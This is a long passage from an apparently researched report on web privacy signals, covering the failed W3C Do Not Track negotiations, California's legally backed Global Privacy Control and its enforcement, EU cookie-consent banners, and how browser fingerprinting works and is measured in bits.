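The first formal proposals went to two different bodies. Microsoft sent one to the W3C in February 2011, and Mayer, Narayanan and Stamm sent another, *Do Not Track* (2011), to the IETF in March. The IETF draft covered both the signal and the duties that came with it, and *Do Not Track, Meet IETF* (Mayer, 2011) called it "a clear instruction manual" for browser makers and advertising networks. The draft later expired, and the negotiation took place at the W3C.

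About a hundred people attended a W3C workshop at Princeton in April 2011. W3C's *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop* (2011) remarked that it might be surprising that so many companies put engineering effort into "a relatively narrow goal". Participants tried to define tracking by humming for the option they preferred, which standards engineers do to gauge opinion without counting votes. They split fairly evenly among a broad definition, one limited to targeted advertising, and a compromise, though nobody called the compromise unacceptable. One participant later complained to Tene and Hughes that billions of dollars were at stake and the group was deciding by who hummed louder.

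The working group first met that September. Its charter set two tests of success: stable specifications, and adoption by browsers and industry.

An agreement looked closest in February 2012, when the major browser makers agreed at a White House event to build in the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American advertising associations, promised to add browser signals to the ways people could refuse targeted adverts, and expected to finish within nine months. In March the FTC asked for more than the DAA had promised. It published five principles for Do Not Track, one of which was that it should limit data collection as well as the adverts people saw. Consumer Watchdog's *Is a Do Not Track Agreement Possible?* called the FTC's position a "big stick" that might push companies into a deal.

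### Do not target or do not collect

Suppose someone reads about arthritis on one site and then visits a newspaper's site. If Do Not Track means "do not target", the ad company ads.example may record both visits but must not use the first to choose an advert for the second. If it means "do not collect", ads.example must not record the visits at all. Advertisers preferred the first meaning. Privacy groups and the FTC wanted the second, because a stored record can leak or a government can demand it, even if it is never used to target adverts.

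W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013) describes two attempts at a compromise, one of which would have let companies keep a general record, such as the newspaper's name, while deleting the article's address. Advertising representatives replied that they needed full addresses to detect fraud and to prove they had delivered adverts, and that they needed them for up to seven years for accounting. Privacy advocates concluded that little would ever be deleted.

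In the other attempt, Mozilla, Stanford researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested sorting people into groups of at least 1,024 with similar interests, so that an advertiser could reach a group without being able to identify its members. The advertising industry was open to targeting groups but insisted on using a unique cookie to work out who belonged in each, and that cookie was the thing the advocates most wanted to get rid of.

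By June 2013 the group had two rival texts. Peter Swire, a law professor and one of the two chairs, had written a draft that defined tracking as keeping or using data after a page had loaded, if the data could be tied to a particular user or device. The DAA's text covered only the list of sites or pages a person had visited. Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained in dozens of emails what the DAA's definition would allow. A company could give cookie number 1234 a score of 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers, delete the web addresses behind the scores, and keep using the scores to choose adverts. This would not count as tracking, so it could continue for people who had switched on Do Not Track.

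In July the chairs chose Swire's draft over the DAA's text. Their memorandum defends that decision, but its account of the scoring relies on Wiley's own explanations, and Apple and an association of online publishers objected to the DAA's text, as did privacy advocates. The chairs were right to reject it, because few people who ticked a box marked "Do Not Track" would have expected a company to go on scoring their interests from the sites they visited.

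### Microsoft switches the signal on

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user changed the setting. In June the working group reached consensus that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft kept to its plan in August. *Stakeholders and High Stakes* (2018), a book chapter on the negotiations, cites press reports that Apache, a widely used web server program, was set in September to ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal, and that Yahoo announced in October that it would do the same.

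The advertising companies had expected few people to use the setting they were negotiating over. Their own opt-out tool had fewer than two million users in a country of over 300 million, according to a privacy advocate quoted in W3C's memorandum. In July 2013, Mike Zaneis of the IAB told the group that 20–25% of users were already sending the signal, that his members expected the figure to approach 50% soon, and that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable". Mozilla had needed only 13 lines of code to add the signal to its browser. Antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could add it too, and Wiley reported predictions that, as a result, more than 80% of users would send it.

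Advertisers argued that a setting most people never saw was no evidence of what they wanted. That is true whether the setting is on or off, so someone who has never opened the privacy menu has not agreed to tracking either. Fielding and Singer make a more practical case for leaving the signal off by default, because it prevents nothing by itself and works only if recipients believe a person chose it. This was a sensible tactic, but it also gave the companies being asked to stop tracking a large say in which requests counted.

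Web agents could revive this dispute. If an agent's maker attached "do not keep this customer's data" to every booking, ticket sellers could object, as Yahoo did, that the software company had made the choice. The agent would need evidence that the customer had asked for the restriction.

### How the group made decisions and who took part

The W3C told the working group that votes were a last resort and that the chairs would decide when the group had reached consensus. Jonathan Mayer, then a Stanford graduate student and one of the group's most active members, told Tene and Hughes that the rules "pretty much changed depending on the time" and on whom one asked. Early on, the chairs wanted agreement from three camps: companies that tracked people, browser makers, and user advocates. Later, participants settled some questions by typing "+1" or "-1", which is close to a majority vote. For the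 July 2013 decision, the chairs invited written objections to both texts and then chose between them.

When nobody knows how many objections will block a text, it makes sense to bring as many allies as possible. The DAA attended with four of its member associations and several of those associations' member companies. Mayer thought the aim was to make it very hard for the group to agree on anything the advertisers disliked. Companies with revenue of $50 million or more paid over $68,000 to take part, smaller companies and large charities paid $7,900, and the smallest organisations paid $2,250.

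The chairs could admit "invited experts" free of charge. In early 2014 there were seven, alongside 99 participants from 42 organisations. The seven were three privacy advocates, two academics, a technologist from a European regulator and a member of a libertarian think tank. They volunteered their time, while companies sent salaried lawyers and lobbyists. Small advertising firms complained that only multinationals could afford the fees and travel and spare the hours. No one in the group had a mandate from ordinary users, and participants disagreed about whom the invited experts represented.

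By 10 March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences, typically ninety minutes each, for a total of nearly 160 hours. It had also held eight in-person meetings lasting several days each, exchanged over 9,000 messages and opened 242 numbered issues. Closing one issue often opened others. The chairs could not impose a compromise, and when Swire tried to speed up the process by writing one, participants on several sides questioned his authority to do so.

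Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the best outcome for industry was for the talks to produce nothing, because companies could keep tracking people while the talks continued. Tene and Hughes accept that companies lost nothing by stalling, but they doubt that companies shared a single strategy. Some company representatives were more worried that a competitor would use the standard to gain an advantage. One participant saw Microsoft's default as a move against Google.

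Tene and Hughes, both officers of a professional association for privacy staff, thank only six interviewees, two of whom worked for government bodies that had run their own negotiations. They quote Mayer far more often than anyone else. The study is therefore stronger on procedure, where W3C records support it, than on what the advertisers intended.

### The departures of 2013

In February 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox would block third-party cookies automatically. In *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*, Mayer told the trade publication AdExchanger that leverage had passed from advertisers to consumers because browser makers could now protect people without the advertisers' consent. He had expected the industry to soften its position, but it had not.

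In May the group met in Sunnyvale, California. The DAA's lawyer presented a draft plan that would have made ignoring the signal a breach of the DAA's own code, giving the standard some means of enforcement. In return, the signal would have been off by default, and users could have turned it on only in their browser's settings. The group couldn't agree on the terms. The European digital rights association EDRi complained in *ENDitorial* (2013) that participants had gone to great lengths to accommodate the advertising platforms and had achieved little.

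Mayer left the working group in July, Swire in August and the DAA on 17 September. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page lists no in-person meetings after the one in Sunnyvale.

The remaining participants finished the signal specification and published it as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C asks developers to try out a text (The National Law Review, *Web Standards Group Releases Candidate Recommendation*). The compliance document reached the same stage in April 2016. The specifications could advance further only if they were in actual use.

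### Law as an argument

Members of W3C groups often describe their work as separate from the law, because laws differ between countries and web standards are global. *What Rules the Internet?* (Rossi, 2020) examined whether this was true. Rossi used scripts to find legal terms in more than 340,000 emails from 53 W3C mailing lists, read a selection of the messages, and interviewed ten members of the Do Not Track group and of a second W3C group on privacy.

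The emails were full of legal argument. In November 2011 Ninja Marnau, a lawyer at a German data protection authority, warned that the group would miss its chance to address European law on cookies if it exempted first parties. Wiley answered that most of the regulators he had spoken to thought the law was really aimed at third-party advertising cookies. They disagreed about what the law required, but neither suggested that it was irrelevant. In March 2012 an American privacy advocate forwarded a letter from the chairman of the EU's data protection authorities, who insisted that Do Not Track had to stop tracking, not just targeted adverts.

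Rossi argues that debating values openly threatens consensus, whereas citing a law lets people defend their values as a technical requirement. Legal pressure also brought companies into the negotiations. Sid Stamm, an engineer at Mozilla, recalled the FTC telling advertisers to settle the matter with the technologists or have the FTC settle it for them.

None of these laws required companies to obey the signal. In 2011 members of Congress introduced three bills with "Do Not Track" in their titles, and none passed. A California law of 2013 required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. In 2015 European data protection authorities sent the group a list of changes that would let the signal count as valid consent under EU law, but the group left most of them out. The authorities' main objection was that the rules covered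 only third parties, an objection Marnau had raised four years earlier.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, gave the group another reason to continue. When the group asked for more time in December 2016, the W3C's chief executive doubted that the coming European rules pointed to Do Not Track. Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had led the European Parliament's work on the GDPR, wrote in support of an extension. So did Aleecia McDonald, a former chair of the group, despite her reluctance to discuss Do Not Track further. The W3C renewed the group's charter in January 2017 and extended it in 2018.

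Rossi shows convincingly that law shaped the debate. Counting and reading emails cannot show whether a legal duty would have changed what companies did.

By October 2018 the group's remaining members were drafting an explanation for its closure, and they disagreed about the reason. Matthias Schunter, the chair, proposed to write that sites, third parties and "the ecosystem at large" had been unwilling to adopt the specification. Fielding (2018) rejected this as "false in general" and warned against guessing at motives, since the specification might be "too poorly written or just not interesting enough". The published text mentions only insufficient deployment and the lack of any sign of planned support. Jia (2019), announcing the closure for the W3C, wrote that "adoption has not proceeded".

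### Which explanations fit the evidence

People give five explanations for Do Not Track's failure: nobody agreed what the signal meant, Microsoft's default setting ruined it, the W3C was the wrong place to negotiate, advertisers had too much to lose, and no law required anyone to comply.

The group eventually agreed on a definition of tracking, so the lack of one can't fully explain why the negotiation failed. Both final documents define tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across sites run by different companies, or using such data outside the site it came from. The DAA had already left, so the agreement included fewer parties than it appears to. Still, a company that had held back only because the request was unclear could then have complied.

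Microsoft's default seriously damaged the negotiations. All six of Tene and Hughes's interviewees called it a turning point, and Zaneis's figures show why advertisers lost interest in a deal. But the argument over tracking was more than a year old by then, and the finished standard forbade such defaults. It also let sites send the reply D to browsers that broke this rule. A company that objected only to Microsoft's conduct could have ignored Internet Explorer and honoured Firefox, whose users had to find the setting and turn it on themselves.

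Wiley answered that a server cannot tell who added the "do not track" line to a request. This was a real problem, and advertising companies contributed to it. PPC Land reports that MoPub, an advertising exchange, told bidders that it marked every request "do not track". But a site that doubted a signal could have asked the visitor, and the specification included a way to record the answer. Sites that asked would have lost some of their tracking, which suggests that advertisers worried about the number of signals at least as much as whether visitors had chosen to send them. Signals and doubts about them increased together, so the evidence can't fully separate the two concerns.

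The choice of the W3C explains the delay better than it explains the outcome. Tene and Hughes recommend clear rules on voting and representation, an early draft to argue over, and a chair with the power to record decisions. Such rules would probably have saved the group a year or more. Doty, who edited the compliance document to the end, likewise argues in the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020) for understanding and improving these negotiations between companies, governments and advocates. But better procedure mostly helps negotiators agree on a text. A US government agency ran a similar negotiation over privacy notices in mobile apps and had a finished code by July 2013, but Tene and Hughes could not tell whether any company would adopt it. There is no evidence that the IETF would have done better. Mayer's draft expired there without a real trial,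 and browser makers had ignored the IETF's own rule on third-party cookies.

The remaining explanations are the advertisers' interests and the absence of a legal duty. All the large browser makers sent the signal, which cost them almost nothing, but too few advertising companies honoured it, which would have cost them money. Browser makers were also slow to support the harder parts, such as storing exceptions. This gave reluctant companies a further excuse, because Doty and colleagues meant their rules to apply only to browsers that could handle the entire signal specification.

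Breaches were hard to detect as well, because the reply N ("not tracking") is a claim about what happens on a company's own servers. A user might notice a cookie from ads.example, but it would prove little, since the rules allowed some data collection for security and billing. Replying N also exposed a company to more legal risk than staying silent. As with P3P, the FTC could act against a company that broke a public promise, but it had no such case against one that had promised nothing.

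The history of Do Not Track can't show which of these two causes mattered more, because advertisers had both a reason to refuse and the freedom to refuse throughout. There are hints that outside pressure worked. The DAA made its largest promise when the FTC was pressing hardest, and Mayer noticed signs of concessions from advertisers when browser makers threatened technical countermeasures. Europe doesn't provide the missing comparison, because the GDPR regulated tracking without naming Do Not Track as a signal that companies had to obey. A proposed EU regulation would have made browser settings binding on third parties, but it was still a proposal when the group closed. A fair test needs a similar signal, sent to companies with the same reasons to ignore it, in a place where the law requires them to obey it. Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal that California and several other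 US states require many companies to honour, comes close to providing that test.

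## Browser signals and consent rules backed by law

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that tells websites not to sell or share a person's data. It works much like Do Not Track, but California and at least eleven other US states require businesses to honour it, and California has penalised companies for ignoring it since 2022. More sites have complied as the law has tightened, but researchers found that fewer than half of the sites they could check recorded the request correctly. European law has long required consent for most cookies, but it did not give browsers a common way to send a person's answer, so websites ask with banners.

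### What the browser sends and what it means

Under W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a browser with GPC switched on adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to every request, and scripts on the page can read the same setting. If the user hasn't chosen the setting, the browser leaves the line out, and servers must ignore any other value, such as `Sec-GPC: 0`. The editors deliberately left no room for additions to the signal because developers tend to look for its exact text, and their checks would miss a longer version.

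GPC is a narrow request that a site not sell a person's data, share it with anyone the person didn't mean to deal with, or use it to target adverts across sites. It doesn't cover deleting data. Suppose a Californian with GPC switched on reads the newspaper's site. The newspaper may still record which articles they open and use that record to choose its own adverts. It may also give the record to a service provider, such as an analytics firm, whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own business. But the newspaper may not sell the record to ads.example, or share it so that ads.example can target the reader on other sites.

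A site can publish a file stating that it supports GPC. More than 385,000 sites had done so by August 2026, according to the submission in *WG New Spec* (2026), a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group. Like the P3P policies before it, the file is only a declaration and doesn't show what happened to any particular visitor's data.

### How California made the signal binding

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets Californians opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. It covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. "Sale" includes exchanging data for something of value other than money. "Sharing" means passing data on for advertising based on someone's activity across companies' sites, whether or not anyone pays.

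At first, people had to opt out one site at a time. Kim and Grenda (2026) date California's first regulation on automatic signals to August 2020 in *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations*, two months before a group of technologists launched Global Privacy Control (GPC). In January 2021, Attorney General Xavier Becerra said GPC met the legal requirements.

The regulation does this by giving the signal the legal status of a customer's request. Section 7025, reproduced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), requires a business to treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser or device and for any profile linked to it. A business that keeps selling the data is therefore refusing a request that the CCPA requires it to grant. The agency, known as CalPrivacy, enforces the CCPA alongside the attorney general.

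CalPrivacy's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) describes what a business must do when it receives an opt-out signal. The business must act as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days at most. If the visitor is logged in, the opt-out covers the whole account. The opt-out overrides any earlier site setting that allowed data sales, though the business may ask the visitor to reconsider. Since January 2026, the site has had to show visitors that it has processed their signal.

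| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the browser sends | `DNT: 1`, `DNT: 0` or nothing | `Sec-GPC: 1` or nothing |
| What it asks | Don't track me across sites | Don't sell or share my data, or use it to target adverts across sites |
| Who defined the key words | A W3C working group | California's legislature and voters |
| Who mainly has to act | Third parties such as ads.example | The business that sells or shares the data, often the site itself |
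| On by default | Only in specialised privacy browsers | In any tool whose users would expect it |
| The site's answer | One of several codes | An optional file and, in California, a visible confirmation |
| Legal duty in California | Disclose how the site responds | Treat the signal as an opt-out |
| Cost of ignoring it | None, unless the company had promised to obey | Financial penalties and orders to change the site |

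Several of these things changed at once, so a simple comparison can't show that the law made the difference. Better evidence comes from *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), which measured the top 25,000 websites before and after amendments to the CCPA took effect on 1 January 2023. The number of sites honouring GPC rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023 and 814 in November 2023. Browsers sent the same signal throughout, so the legal change is the most likely cause of the increase.

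The amendments also rewarded sites that honoured automatic signals by letting them remove the "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link from their homepages. But most sites that removed the link offered no way to opt out afterwards.

### Penalties since 2022

California's first GPC case was against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. PPC Land gives the sums for the first five cases below, and *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes the sixth.

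| Date | Company | Sum | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | It ignored GPC |
| July 2025 | Healthline, a health publisher | $1.55 million | 118 advertising cookies appeared after investigators had opted out by banner, link and GPC |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a rural retailer | $1.35 million | It ignored GPC |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | It linked people's data across devices but did not apply opt-outs as widely |
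| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school events | $1.1 million | It ignored GPC and offered no adequate way to opt out |
| November 2026 | Polaris, a vehicle maker | $910,986 | It ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel |

Colorado and Connecticut joined California in announcing an investigation of suspected offenders in September 2025, and the Polaris inquiry led to Minnesota's first case under its privacy law. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines* reports two more California settlements over opt-outs, one with the car rental company Hertz for $1.55 million and one with the clothing company Filson for $218,000. CalPrivacy announced the Hertz fine on 17 November 2026 in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*.

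The six cases in the table total about $8.9 million over more than four years, and several of them covered other violations too. That is very little for companies the size of Disney, and some will have judged the risk worth taking. But the settlements also require companies to change their practices. Disney must run a compliance monitoring programme for three years, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

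### How many sites comply

Every company whose content loads on a page receives the GPC signal, but many advertisers instead read the visitor's choice from a consent string, a short code in which the site's software records what the visitor has allowed. The IAB, the trade association that fought Do Not Track, sets the string's format through its technical arm. Researchers can therefore switch GPC on, visit a site and check whether the string changes to "opted out".

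In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested compliance three times over five months. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) repeated the test with California internet addresses and also examined what advertisers received. The privacy company webXray looked for cookies instead, as The Markup reported in *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026).

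| Study | Sample | Test with GPC switched on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausladen and colleagues | 11,708 sites, December 2023 to April 2024 | Did all of a site's privacy strings show an opt-out? | 43–45% of the 3,226 to 3,566 sites that sold or shared data and had a string |
| Aziz and Wilson | 7,896 sites, August 2025 | Did the IAB's strings show an opt-out? | 46.6% of 1,310 sites with the older string, 47.2% of 1,092 with the newer one |
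| webXray | 7,634 sites, March 2026 | Did the site still set advertising cookies? | 55% did |

The first two results cover only part of the market. About two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data in Hausladen's sample had no string to check, and their compliance could be better or worse than that of the sites that had one.

A correct string also has no effect if it never reaches the advertiser. Aziz and Wilson found that sites never sent one to 82.7% of the advertisers in their data. They then tried several ways of opting out and counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. Between 5% and 7% of sites stopped loading the pixels. Most loaded fewer, but 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of those pixels may have been legal, because an advertiser can act as a service provider under a contract that outsiders can't read.

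webXray's figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The company found that Google set a cookie in 86% of cases despite the signal, Microsoft in 50% and Meta in 69%. Yet the CCPA restricts selling and sharing data, and doesn't forbid cookies. Microsoft replied that some of its cookies serve operational purposes, and Google that the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of its products. Google's documentation states that it shows only non-personalised adverts when it receives GPC in states that require this, according to PPC Land. The blog Pixel Envy notes that webXray markets its tool to litigators, so it gains from finding violations. Its audit is a good reason to investigate these companies but doesn't count their offences.

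Part of the trouble is that trackers can start before a site's consent software loads, as Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) show in slides for CalPrivacy's overview. The trackers may therefore collect data before the software is ready. The browser sends GPC with its first request, so a site that checks it immediately can keep the trackers from starting.

On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on new rules for opt-out signals. The law firm WSGR lists four changes that the agency's board had asked for in August: name Global Privacy Control (GPC) in the regulations, explain how it applies to profiles without a name attached, require more businesses to report how many opt-outs they receive, and clarify that sites must honour the signal before they run trackers that sell or share data.

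Breaches of a legally backed browser signal are easier to detect than breaches of Do Not Track, because a regulator can send thousands of sites the same signal and compare the results. Regulators can also demand contracts and server records that researchers never see.

### The browser requirement and the W3C draft

Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer Global Privacy Control (GPC), but PPC Land reports that Chrome, Safari and Edge lack built-in support. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed on 8 October 2025, requires browsers to provide an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) quotes the requirement that the setting be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure". The law covers desktop and mobile browsers but doesn't require them to turn the signal on by default. A browser maker that complies isn't liable when a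 website ignores the signal.

The IETF had no such power over Netscape and Microsoft. The requirement could have a large effect on traffic. Amazon received about 349.5 million opt-out requests for targeted advertising in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on. The requirement did not yet apply to Chrome.

The extra traffic may well revive the old argument over defaults. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association, supported new regulations in *Development of Opt-Out Preference Signal regulations* (2025) but urged CalPrivacy to ensure that signals "represent authentic consumer choices". Advertisers made much the same argument about Internet Explorer 10. This time they have weaker grounds for refusing the signals, because section 7025 requires only that the tool make clear to consumers what the signal does, and gives businesses no right to reject signals whose origin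 they doubt.

The W3C has not finished the GPC specification. It adopted GPC as a formal project in November 2024, and PPC Land dates the current Working Draft to 11 June 2026. In October the Technical Architecture Group said it was "satisfied, but with concerns". Its reviewers worried that a signal built around American laws, with no way to extend it, might be adopted less widely elsewhere.

California didn't have to wait for the W3C, because section 7025 covers any signal in a format that businesses commonly use and recognise. The first of the four conditions, an agreed text, required much less than consensus among everyone affected. Browsers and sites needed one stable line of code, and the statute supplied the definitions that the Do Not Track group had argued over for years.

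California also has a stronger claim to decide than that group does. Voters approved the 2020 amendments, and businesses can comment on draft rules and challenge them in court. Awkwardly, Ashkan Soltani, a former editor of the GPC specification, became the first executive director of the agency that enforces it. People outside California had no vote, although many of them will use browsers that its law has changed.

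### Europe: consent by banner

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires a site to get a visitor's consent before storing or reading data on their device, unless this is strictly necessary. The GDPR later tightened the definition of consent. A business in California may sell data until someone objects, but one in Europe must treat silence as a refusal. A European site that wanted advertising money therefore had to get people to click "accept", and it designed the consent screen itself.

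IAB Europe, the advertising industry's European association, offered sites a shared system for handling consent, the Transparency and Consent Framework. A banner asks the visitor to allow or refuse particular uses of their data by particular companies. Software called a consent management platform encodes the answers in a string that advertisers on the page can read. This gave Europe a common format for passing answers from sites to advertisers, but nothing carried a standing answer from the browser to the site, so people had to choose again on each new site.

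Audits found widespread violations. In the research that Aziz and Wilson review, between 40% and 92% of websites, depending on the sample, set tracking cookies before visitors had agreed, and some kept setting them after an explicit refusal. Consent platforms sometimes recorded a "yes" before the visitor had chosen, or after the visitor had withdrawn consent. Two studies found advertisers overriding refusals on more than 70% of sampled sites by claiming a "legitimate interest", another legal ground for using data. The industry closed that loophole in version 2.2 of its framework, after regulators began looking into it.

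Courts and regulators also found fault with the banners and the framework:

- In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Planet49* case that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.
- In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept.
- In February 2022 the Belgian authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework itself. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the consent string can be personal data, and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it. A Brussels court kept the fine in place in 2025 but did not hold IAB Europe responsible for what advertisers did with the data afterwards.

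The two French fines alone were more than twenty times the total of California's six GPC settlements, so weak penalties can't fully explain Europe's poor record. Enforcement also took a lot of work, because each banner had its own wording and buttons and an investigator had to judge them one by one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR that would make machine-readable privacy signals enforceable. The proposal was part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. On 18 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position that dropped the article. In its headline, PPC Land linked the decision to lobbying by Google and described €40–50 billion as at stake. The European Parliament could still try to restore the article, but for now no EU law requires sites to obey a browser's signal.

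Adopting GPC unchanged wouldn't remove the banners. A peer-reviewed study by Zimmeck, Zuiderveen Borgesius and four others, which PPC Land covered in May 2026, concluded that the signal could reduce their number. But "sell" and "share" have no settled meaning in the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Directive requires consent to store a cookie even if nobody sells the data. Zimmeck has suggested that European law could treat GPC as withdrawing consent to behavioural advertising. Companies wouldn't have to follow that reading unless a legislator, regulator or court adopted it.

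### Where the law stops

Identical signals can therefore have different legal effects. `Sec-GPC: 1` from a browser in Los Angeles is a binding request to a business that the CCPA covers. The same signal from a browser in Leeds may have no legal effect, and the W3C draft lets sites interpret it as they think appropriate where no legal requirement applies. With a web agent, the traveller may be in one place and the cloud browser that books the ticket in another. The ticket seller would see the server's location and could apply the wrong state's rules.

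The agent may also fail to send the traveller's GPC signal to a site. If it works inside the traveller's own browser, the browser attaches GPC as usual, but a cloud browser doesn't have the traveller's settings unless the agent's maker copies them. Kim and Grenda list "AI handling of GPC" among the topics that people raised in comments to CalPrivacy, but it isn't among the four changes the board asked for.

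Penalties also depend on knowing whom to punish. Investigators could visit the websites of Sephora, Disney and Hertz, and these companies have offices, lawyers and reputations. Someone who runs ticket-buying bots from rented servers under a false name has none of these. A law can make established agent makers respect a seller's "no resale" signal, but the seller still needs a technical way to refuse orders from anonymous bots.

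A signal's meaning also has to be precise enough for a court to apply. The terms "sell" and "share" in GPC already had statutory definitions. A ticket seller that published the signal "no agents at checkout" would have no such definition. A court would have to decide whether the signal covered a browser that fills in a saved address, a screen reader that presses the button for a blind customer, or an agent that prepares the order and leaves the last click to the traveller. A legislature that wants to make such a signal binding will have to settle those cases first.

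## Fingerprinting: a practice that is hard to detect

Browser fingerprinting means recognising a browser by its characteristics, such as its screen size, language and graphics chip, instead of by a cookie. It leaves nothing on the device for the visitor to delete or for a regulator to find. Standards bodies can make browsers reveal less, but they can't stop a site from comparing what browsers still reveal. Researchers have recently used the same technique to recognise AI agents.

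### How a site builds a fingerprint

Suppose ads.example has a script on the newspaper's page. The browser has already sent some details with its request, including its version and preferred languages. The script reads more, such as the screen resolution, time zone, memory and type of graphics chip. It may also have the browser draw a hidden image, because different graphics hardware and drivers produce slightly different pixels. It then combines the results into one short number, which is always the same for the same results. The next day the script runs on the ticket seller's site and gets the same number. From this, ads.example can infer that the same browser probably visited both sites, even if the user deleted every cookie in between.

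*Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025), the W3C's guidance on the subject, distinguishes between passive and active fingerprinting. Passive fingerprinting uses only what the browser sends anyway, so nobody outside the site can see it happen. Active fingerprinting runs code in the browser, which researchers can in principle detect. But the script usually sends the raw data to a server, which combines it where researchers can't see. Honest sites also collect much of the same data. *Byte by Byte* (2025) reproduces a list of functions that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, flags as especially revealing. One of them reads the screen width, which many pages need for their layout.

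### Measuring traits in bits

If a share *p* of browsers has a certain trait, then learning that a visitor's browser has it gives a site this much information:

−log₂ *p* bits

Each bit of identifying information halves the number of browsers the visitor could be using. A trait shared by half of all browsers gives 1 bit, and a trait shared by 1 in 1,000 gives log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits.

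Bits add up only if the traits are independent, so four traits of 10 bits each may not be enough to identify a browser. Suppose one browser in eight runs on an iPhone (3 bits) and one in four runs on a device with an Apple graphics chip (2 bits). Every iPhone has an Apple chip, so once a site has recognised an iPhone, the chip adds no information, and the two traits together give 3 bits rather than 5. In general, a second trait adds −log₂(p) bits, where p is the share of browsers with the first trait that also have the second.

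Researchers usually report a trait's entropy, which is the average number of bits it gives across a group of browsers. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) measured 13 traits of 8,400 American browsers. The detailed name of the graphics chip was the most revealing at 6.8 bits, followed by the screen resolution at 5.5. The 13 separate figures add up to about 33 bits, enough to single out anyone on Earth, but the combined fingerprint gave only 12.1. The combined figure is lower partly because the traits overlap, and partly because a sample of 8,400 can't give more than log₂(8,400), or about 13 bits, however different the browsers are.

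*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found the same two effects with WebGPU, a new feature that lets web pages run calculations on the graphics chip. WebGPU tests alone could tell apart all 1,095 browsers in the sample, which amounts to 10.1 bits. Combined with a list of older traits, the tests added only 0.14 bits, because the older traits already made 90% of the browsers unique.

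### How identifiable browsers are

Berke and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies, by Eckersley, by Laperdrix and colleagues, and by Gómez-Boix and colleagues.

| Study | Browsers in the sample | Share with a unique fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Eckersley, 2010 | 470,161, from visitors to a test site | 84–94%, depending on whether Flash or Java was available |
| Laperdrix and colleagues, 2016 | 118,934, from visitors to a test site | 90% on desktop, 81% on mobile |
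| Gómez-Boix and colleagues, 2018 | Over 2 million, from readers of a French news site | 33.6% |
| Berke and colleagues, data from December 2023 | 8,400, from paid participants in the US | 60% |

The first two results are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the visitors came from technology sites and probably had unusual browsers. Browsers have also changed. The list of installed plugins was the most revealing trait in Eckersley's study, but Chromium now gives every site the same fixed list. The French study covered ordinary readers, but most of them shared a language and a time zone.

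A browser that is unique among 8,400 may match many others among millions, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that a tracker could pick out 60% of Americans. But a tracker can use more than these 13 traits. Doty and Ritter note that for some groups of people, the browser's network address and its description of itself are often enough to identify it.

Fingerprints also change, for instance when a browser updates. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which half of the browsers' fingerprints changed within five days, though trackers can often match the new fingerprint to the old one. Of 80 browsers that returned to Santos-Grueiro's test page, only 45 had the same combined fingerprint every time. Berke and colleagues found that older people and people with lower incomes were easier to single out by their fingerprints.

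### How many sites use it

Nobody knows how many sites fingerprint their visitors, and the usual way of counting them misses many. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites an older study by Iqbal and colleagues, who found fingerprinting on more than a quarter of the 10,000 most popular sites and more than 10% of the top 100,000. Another study, using a stricter measure, found severe fingerprinting on 8% of the top 100,000.

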